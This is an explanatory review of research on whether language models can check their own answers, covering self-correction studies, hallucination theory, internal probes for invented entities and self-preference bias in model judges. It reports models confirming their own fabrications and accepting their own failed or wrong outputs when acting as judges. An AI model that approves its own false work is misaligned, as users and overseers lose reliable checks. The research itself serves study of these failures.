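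The neutral prompt mostly prevented damage and added a small gain. Huang and colleagues saw a similar result in GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature. When they simply asked it to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy after two rounds was half a point lower on both mathematics and common sense, or one question in 200. So despite their opposing titles, the two papers largely agree that revision makes little difference to GPT-4 models when the prompt is mild. Llama 2, however, still lost about 20 points on both tests with the same mild prompt. Wording can also push a model into abandoning a correct answer, as "Are you sure?" often does.

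Temperature mattered for GPT-3.5 but made little difference to GPT-4 at ordinary settings. With the neutral prompt and a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's score fell by 1.9 points instead of rising. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-3.5 tends to give its verdict before its reasons, so one unluckily sampled token can reverse the verdict, whereas GPT-4 reasons first. Most chat windows don't let users change the temperature.

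Some of the benefit of revision may come simply from reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining itself, and 75.92% after a check in which it gave its reasons before reaching a verdict. It also scored 75.92% when it reasoned from the start and revised nothing.

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. Liu and colleagues reply that a model sometimes answers wrongly even though its parameters contain the right answer, and that a second attempt can recover it. This explanation is plausible for a mistake about a real person or a sum, but not for an invented case like *Varghese*.

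### Tasks that are easy to check

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed studies published up to May 2024 and asked whether each had given the model a fair chance to answer well the first time. They found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the Game of 24, for instance, it can be hard to find a way to combine four numbers to make 24, but checking a proposed solution takes only simple arithmetic.

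They also found wide agreement that models can revise well when they get reliable feedback, for example from running a program. Models have a harder time producing that feedback themselves, although large-scale training can help. Web search helps too, but it makes comparisons harder. Some studies let the model search only while revising, so their gains may come more from the search than from the revision. A user with a search tool can also use it for the first answer.

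Most of the studies in the survey used simple prompts for the feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues suggest that more careful ones might do better. They also note that lists are unusually suitable for self-correction, because a model can check each item separately, as in Chain-of-Verification.

Fabrications often come in lists, such as the cases in a legal brief, and a writer can delete an invented case without replacing it. The fix-and-break formula applies only when a wrong answer needs a right one in its place. In the earlier example of 100 details, the model rejected 12 invented ones and 6 real ones. Deleting all 18 would raise the share of real details from 60% to 66%, though 28 inventions would remain. If the model had to replace the 18 instead, it would need six correct replacements just to make up for the real details it lost.

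### Newer models and remembered facts

*AhaPro* (2026), a paper on models' sudden changes of direction while solving puzzles, still describes self-correction as unreliable without outside feedback, citing Huang's study. But Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that newer models can gain a great deal from it on some kinds of task.

Their clearest case was SAT, a type of logic problem. Each problem lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and the solver has to find values that satisfy all of them. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after revision.

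| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
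| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

On SAT problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from the change in instructions, because the first prompt asked the model to analyse the formula and find a solution, while the second told it to check the conditions one at a time. Stav and colleagues made sure the second prompt contained no new information about the problem, but they didn't test whether a vote among several fresh answers would have done as well.

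Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revising its clues in Codenames, a word game where a player gives a one-word clue that points to several target words. It changed its clue in almost 99% of turns, good clues included, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. In 2023, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake on school mathematics, approving almost everything it had written.

Reasoning models complicate the question because they may catch mistakes before they answer, so the first answer a user sees may already be a revised one. Kamoi and colleagues mention an early example, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, which was trained to recognise its own mistakes and did very well in mathematics, science and programming.

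That may be why revision added so little for Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the table (Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH, Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE). Gemini Pro also had fewer errors to fix, but this can't be the whole explanation, because it fixed 9% of its wrong answers on the BBEH short-answer questions, compared with 22% for DeepSeek V3.1. Either it had already caught the easy mistakes while reasoning, or the remaining ones were too hard for it.

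These gains don't clearly extend to facts recalled from memory. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to check an answer in each of the 23 BBEH tasks, and the higher the rating, the more revision tended to help (a rank correlation of 0.65). Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, but fell by 2.5 points on questions about sport and 4.3 on film recommendations, both rated hard to check. The sport questions are probably the closest of these to factual recall.

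Revision raised scores on HLE even though the questions require expert knowledge, but the number of answers that changed suggests that the models were making a second attempt at the questions more than reliably checking their first. DeepSeek V3.1 got 27 of 200 questions right at first. Revision made 17 of those answers wrong and corrected 30 of the other 173, so accuracy rose by 6.5 points. It could rise despite the loss of most of the correct answers because there were so few of them to begin with.

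The options given to the model for each of these questions also included the correct answer. When a user asks for a court decision, the model has no such list to choose from.

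## Why is an invented fact hard to check from memory?

A model can check its solution to a logic puzzle against the rules, and it can check a proposed factor of a number by multiplying, however it arrived at either answer. It has no such test for a birth date, so without a search tool it can only recall the date again from the same parameters that produced it the first time.

The *generation-verification gap* is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. If a model has no gap on some kind of question, checking its own answers to those questions helps little. Studies have had conflicting results on whether the gap exists for factual questions, and they used different kinds of wrong answers.

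### Judging its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap by how much a model's checking could improve its answers. Each model answered every question 128 times and then scored each answer. The researchers discarded the answers with low scores and compared the accuracy of the rest with the accuracy of the full set:

gap = accuracy of the answers that pass the check − accuracy of all answers.

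Song and colleagues used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B was right 8.8% of the time and had a gap of 17 points, so its accuracy nearly tripled among the answers it kept. The smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap, although checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits. Song and colleagues suggest that these models couldn't reason well enough to do even that check.

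By contrast, no model had a gap of even one point on 3,610 factual questions from a general-knowledge set called Natural Questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, but its gap was at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues had predicted this, because a model's ability to answer a trivia question depends on whether it learned the fact in training, and checking its answer doesn't supply a fact it never learned.

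Song's measure compares different answers to the same question, while P(True), the probability a model gives to its answer being true, can also be higher on questions the model usually answers correctly. This difference could explain why Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) a useful guide on trivia, which seems to conflict with Song's result. A model could predict fairly well which questions it will get wrong and still be unable to pick out the right answer to any of them. Even that prediction would help someone asking whether *Varghese* is real, if it affected the model's verdict.

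Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model answer a question several times and then pick the best of its own answers. If judging is easier than answering, the chosen answer should be right more often than one picked at random. The researchers ran 56 tests, covering trivia, school mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions, and found no significant advantage in 54 of them. The table shows some of the results on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, as percentages of correct answers.

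| Model | Random attempt | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 37.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 53.2 | 56.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 79.9 | 80.1 |

The two significant gains, for Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, were small and both on trivia. Adding more solved examples to the prompt, or examples with written-out reasoning, made little difference to the Llama 2 chat models. The test is limited because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no better answer to choose. GPT-4-turbo's choices also gave it little advantage on school mathematics, raising its score only from 93.6% to 94.3%, although Song and colleagues found positive gaps there for larger base models that wrote out their reasons before scoring.

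Jiang and colleagues then replaced the wrong attempts at a trivia question with correct answers to other questions, and the models now chose far better than chance. A film title is easy to rule out when the question asks for a city, but a model's own wrong answers are harder because they fit the question. *Varghese* fit because it had a plausible claimant, a real airline and a court that hears such appeals.

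### Facts that a model half remembers

People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and models can do something similar. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, made up 150 facts, such as a cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each fact. During training, they tested whether each model could supply the fact, and whether it could accept the true version and reject a false one. The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated material, the ability to produce the facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly.

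So a gap does exist for facts, at least for those a model has seen a few times. The most likely reason Song and Jiang found so little of it is the source of the wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false versions themselves, and a model's parameters may give such versions no particular support, whereas a model's own wrong answer is one its parameters supported enough to produce. Davidson and colleagues didn't compare the two, so this is a guess, but it would explain why models can be good at rejecting other people's errors and bad at rejecting their own.

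They also tested newer models on real facts. For basketball games played around 2013, GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, so it was much better at checking a score than at remembering it. The 12% of altered scores it accepted are not a false acceptance rate in the sense used here, because GPT-5.4 hadn't produced those scores itself.

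The models' performance depended on how much had been written about the subject. With very little text, they could neither state a fact nor judge whether it was true. With somewhat more, they could judge it but not state it, and with plenty they could do both. They did well on recent share prices but never fully learned the winning lottery numbers from any year. An invented court case has no training text at all, so it belongs with the facts that models can neither state nor judge.

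More reasoning left the overall quality of the GPT-5.4 models' judgments about the same but made them more likely to accept both true and false statements. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest, declined most questions about more obscure subjects, which it almost never got right. But it didn't decline when Davidson and colleagues asked it to verify an answer to the same kind of question.

Another of their experiments suggests why a false statement can survive a check. After the models had learned a made-up fact, the researchers trained them on the same sentences rewritten with a new answer. When asked for the fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. The training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Ordinary text has the same limitation, because people rarely write down which court cases don't exist. *Varghese* is an exception,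 since so many news reports have now called it fake that a newer model may well have learned that it is.

### Why unlearned facts lead to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect producing false statements with failing to recognise them. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

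"Why Language Models Hallucinate" makes its main argument about base models. It divides all plausible statements of someone's birthday into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors, and assumes, generously, that the training text contains no errors. It then defines a quiz called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to label each item valid or not. Half the items are valid statements, appearing as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from *E*.

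A base model can take this quiz without answering a single question, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as labelling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of quiz items it labels wrongly. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text.

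Each error that the model labels valid has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the more of these errors there are, the more often the model writes something false.

Now suppose it labels many valid statements as errors. Then the training text often contains statements to which the model gives a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. If *δ* is small, the model must write such statements about as often as they appear in the training text. Valid ones can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output, so nearly all the other low-probability statements it writes must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each half of the quiz counts for half the score.

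For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The term |*V*|/|*E*| is then 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the model mislabels 20% of the quiz and *δ* is zero, at least 39.5% of its answers are false.

Kalai and colleagues expect *δ* to be small after the first stage of training. If *δ* were large, the model could predict its training text better by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant and rescaling the rest to match. Training should already have made such a simple improvement.

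How badly a model does on the quiz's birthday questions depends on what it has read, because nothing about a person's name predicts the date. Alan Turing found that one can estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the text, then roughly 20% of further questions, drawn in the same way, will concern people the text never covered.

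Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For *N* training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, a *δ* of zero and a million examples, the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples it guarantees 18%. They also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher. A model may remember perfectly well the birthdays it read once. They matter because their number indicates how many others it never read.

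Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a similar result, without questions or "I don't know" replies, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) explains that one form of that earlier bound gives no information once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, without a further assumption about the probabilities.

This doesn't show how a chatbot will answer when a user asks "Is that true?", because the quiz labels come from the probability of a statement, not from the model's answer to a question. A "yes" is new text with its own probability, which later training can change. The bound also works in only one direction. A model with a poor quiz score must write falsehoods, but it's possible to write them with a good score too. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 identified nearly all its invented flights as wrong afterwards.

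The false items in the quiz are also random errors, whereas the fabrications a user sees were written by the model and tend to be the errors it assigns the highest probability. They are therefore probably harder for the model to spot than the quiz errors.

Kalai and colleagues argue that only base models are bound to make such errors. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never fabricate anything. To avoid inventing a person's birthday, it would only have to detect that the birthday wasn't on its list. So a chatbot that lacks a fact could still check its answer well if it could detect that the fact was missing.

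### Signals for unfamiliar names

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which it updates layer by layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks a hidden state down into *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match a feature to something recognisable in the text.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for signs that a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested what Google's Gemma 2 models could recall about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter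 model, the "unknown" feature responded to two made-up names, "Michael Joordan" and the film *20 Angry Men*.

These features also affected the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names while *steering* it, which means artificially strengthening a feature as the model runs. With the "unknown" feature strengthened, the model declined to answer nearly every question. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they instead changed the model's parameters so that it could no longer represent this feature, it declined far less often.

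Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one example, the model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented facts about him with the feature strengthened. The researchers found similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They also traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the model collect facts about a name and carry them to where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these components draw less on the name, and strengthening the "known" feature made them draw more.

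Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A published review of the paper describes a circuit that declines to answer by default, as if every name were unfamiliar. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which switch off the refusal. The review's example of how this can go wrong is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

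If this account is right, a model can fabricate an answer when it recognises a real name but is asked for more than it has stored about that person, as well as when it mistakes an unknown person for a known one. Asking whether the name is real wouldn't expose the invention, just as asking whether *Tseng* is a real case wouldn't expose the false quotation from it.

### Reading inventions from the hidden states

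Ferrando's tests mostly used names in a user's question. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in models' own long answers. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the hidden state at each token to estimate the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail.

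To get training examples, the researchers had models write long answers on many subjects, including biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. A linear probe only reads the model's hidden states, while a LoRA probe also makes small trainable changes to the model so that its hidden states are easier to classify.

The table compares the probes with three older measures on Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity and token entropy measure how unsure the model was of each token as it wrote. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The first three columns give the AUC, as in the test on invented references. The last column gives the share of invented details in LongFact answers that each method caught while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones.

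| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (medical) | TriviaQA (short answers) | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 30% |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 72% |

In the earlier example of 100 details, the imaginary checker also rejected 10% of the real ones, but it caught only 12 of the 40 invented ones (30%). A LoRA probe with the rates above would catch 29 of the 40. A detail that passed the probe would have an 83% chance of being real, compared with 66% for one that passed the imaginary checker.

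The labels are far from perfect, however. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, their labelling method found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes ready for practical use. In one test, they stopped Llama 3.3 70B and replaced its answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score rose too high. Without the probe, the model got fewer than 30% of its attempted answers right on these hard questions. The probe raised that share, but cutting false answers by a worthwhile amount also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

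### Does the model "know" that it is inventing?

The probe results indicate that a classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers can often predict from the model's hidden states which details are false. The model has no such classifier of its own unless training has built one, so the results don't show that it knows a case is fake when it confirms that the case is real.

The probes may not detect anything specific to the act of inventing. Obeso and colleagues fed one model's answers into a second model and used a probe on the second model to detect invented details. The probe's AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own answers. The second model hadn't written the details it was given, so its hidden states can't have contained a record of inventing them. The probe must have used the second model's knowledge of the subject or clues in the text, such as an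 exact date in the life of an obscure person. Probes on larger models did better, which suggests that knowledge matters, although those probes also had larger adapters.

A signal that affects the model's behaviour may still have little influence on its verdict. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features separated these kinds of name from known ones and steering could make it decline to discuss them. Strengthening the features shifted its yes/no answers in the expected direction, but only slightly.

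That is probably the closest of these experiments to what Schwartz did, but most of the unknown names were real entries in Wikidata, and being sure that one knows a film is different from being sure that it exists. The experiment does show that a model can have a usable sign that it lacks information and still tend to answer "yes".

For some fabrications, the sign of unfamiliarity may be missing. If a model tends to decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar, the invented names that reach the user will disproportionately be ones that didn't register as unfamiliar. The invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* combines a real surname with a real airline, and either might have registered as familiar, though nobody has traced this in the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used.

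When asked again, the model processes the same name with the same parameters. A fresh context removes the earlier claim that the case is real, but not whatever made the name register as familiar. The surrounding words also affect the hidden states, so a different question might occasionally change the result. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

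## Do models favour text because they wrote it?

A model shows *self-preference* when it rates its own text above equally good text from another source. A chatbot asked to check its own answer is judging its own text, so self-preference could make it more likely to say "yes". If so, it should confirm *Varghese* more readily when it made up the case itself than when another model did. If it confirms the case only because it lacks information about it, the source should make no difference.

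### Telling bias from quality

In a pairwise test, a judge model picks the better of two unlabelled answers to a question, one its own and one from another source. Many models tend to favour either the first or the second answer because of its position, so researchers usually run the test twice with the order swapped. In a scoring test, the model scores one answer at a time.

A model that usually picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because they may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. For each answer,

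bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

First place is rank 1, so a positive bias means a model placed its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models had a positive bias on average, and the overall average was 1.22 places. The table shows four of the models. The last column is calculated from the other two, since each place of bias corresponds to one of an answer's seven rivals.

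| Judge | Bias (places) | Rivals it ranked below its own answer | Rivals the other judges ranked below that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | about 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | about 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | about 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | about 20% |

Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost all rival answers, but the other judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself fewer wins, but it lost nearly half of them when other models judged the same answers. Qwen 3.5 ranked its own answers low, but still higher than the other judges did.

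Scores and rankings can give opposite results on whether a model favours its own answers. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. It still ranked them higher than the other judges did, presumably because it marked its rivals' answers down even further.

All of these comparisons use the other models as the standard, and those models could be wrong too. Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' judgments.

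### Do models recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* whether models favour their own text because they recognise it as theirs. They use *self-recognition* to mean only that a model can correctly pick out the text it wrote, not that it has any notion of itself.

Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries written by people. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one it had not written, and answered separately which was better and which was its own.

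GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time against summaries by the other two models and by people. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries only from the human ones. When the models were shown a single summary and asked whether they had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and even GPT-4 very rarely said that it had written a summary, including when it had.

The study had no human ratings of quality, but the models' choices still pointed to self-preference. If two models judged by the same standard, the rates at which each chose its own summaries over the other's would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 chose its own over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would choose its own 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the actual rates added up to more than 100%. The models also reversed some of their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.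 GPT-4 did so in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

Panickssery and colleagues then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Both reached more than 90% accuracy. Across the trained and untrained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

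The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They checked whether training had made the models write better summaries, which would be easier to recognise and would deserve the preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or counting their vowels, and these models fit the same linear trend between self-recognition and self-preference. They take this as a sign that no side effect of training explains the trend. It could also mean that any training on pairs of summaries shifts both measures together, for example by making the model more confident in whichever summary it already favoured. Training on recognition did make the models more confident in their choices.

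In a simpler experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with the wrong author. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection. Ansari and colleagues tried correct labels on 200 of the medical questions, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Most of the bias therefore doesn't depend on a label, so the models must be responding to something in the text.

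### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that the models are responding to familiarity, which they measure by *perplexity*. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text as it comes. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p<sub>n</sub>*,

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p<sub>n</sub>*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

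If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 gives a perplexity of 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking tokens to which it gave high probability.

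Wataoka and colleagues first measured the bias against human choices, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement:

bias = agreement with people when they preferred the judge's reply − agreement when they preferred the other reply.

When GPT-4 judged pairs of replies that included one of its own, it agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its reply (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other reply (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the eight had a negative bias, meaning they underrated their own replies.

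The researchers then sorted pairs of replies by the difference in their perplexity. Four of the six models they could test this way favoured the more familiar reply more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the judge had written either reply made little difference. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that these models overrate familiar text, whoever wrote it, and that a model's own text is more familiar to it. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested this explanation on the model with the largest bias.

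A fluent fabrication would also count as familiar. In a made-up citation, most tokens follow a pattern the model has seen many times, such as "v." after a surname or a court's abbreviation before the year. Only a few tokens, such as the digits of a page number, are guesses. Suppose a citation has 20 tokens, 17 with a probability of 0.9 and three guessed digits with a probability of 0.1 each. Its perplexity is about 1.5. If the model had known the digits and also given them 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1. A judge that relied on overall familiarity would have little reason to reject the invented citation.

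Obeso's comparison of detection methods showed that perplexity carries some information about truth. A model that judged only by familiarity would therefore do somewhat better than chance at telling its fabrications from facts. It would probably do worst with obscure real cases, which may look less familiar than a well-formed fake.

### When the model's own answer is wrong

How a model treats its own wrong answers matters most for self-verification. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics problems, short programs and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. They had eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, they call a model's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was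 right and harmful if it was wrong.

Most of the strong models' self-preference was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on MMLU.

Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose that its own answer is the right one in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and that it prefers its own answer in 95% of those (912 pairs) and in 86% of the other 40 (about 34 pairs). When it prefers its own answer, that answer is right in 912 of 946 pairs, or 96.4%. But its own answer is right in 96% of all the pairs, so the preference looks reliable while adding almost no information, as does a "yes" from a checker that accepts nearly everything.

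Still, a model may choose its own wrong answer for some reason other than having written it. The questions a model gets wrong are often hard, and a model that couldn't find the right answer may not recognise it when another model supplies it. GPT-4 may likewise have failed to recognise the better reply in the 278 pairs where people preferred another reply over its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a better one, and replaced it with an answer from another model that had also lost to the same rival. If the judge chose the substitute as often as its own answer, the mistake had nothing to do with authorship. In symbols,

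self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer).

They repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control, including those of Chen and Panickssery. The table shows some of the results. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

| Test | Judge | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
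|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 12.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained after the control. In about half of the experiments, the bias was no longer statistically significant. So most of what earlier studies measured was poor judgment on hard questions, which also affected how the models judged text they hadn't written.

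However, results varied widely, and some models had a negative excess, which lowered the average. The bias persisted most on the questions closest to factual knowledge. Seven of the 11 models still had a significant excess on MMLU, as did all three on TruthfulQA, where about a third of the original bias remained. The larger models tended to keep more of the bias, but they made few mistakes to test. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, for example, is based on 50 wrong answers.

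GPT-4's negative result on summaries may have arisen because the substitutes were better than its own summaries. They came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4, and two summaries can both lose to the same rival even when one is clearly better than the other. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledged this problem and repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise. This check is useful because a judge that believed the wrong answer would have the same reason to choose either version.

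### Yes-or-no verdicts

In all these experiments, a model compares answers, but someone checking a fact usually asks about one answer at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) came closer to that situation by having twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether a single piece of text met a single requirement. For IFEval, a test of following instructions, the requirement might be that a reply contain no commas. For LiveCodeBench, it was that a program pass a particular test. A computer can check both kinds of requirement, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong.

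They took every requirement a text had failed and measured how often the judge said the text had met it, which is the judge's false acceptance rate. They then divided the rate for the judge's own text by its average rate for text from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 models had a ratio clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its high ratio doesn't mean that it accepted most of its mistakes, because a ratio of 20 could come from rates of 20% and 1%. On IFEval, the ratios were mostly just above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

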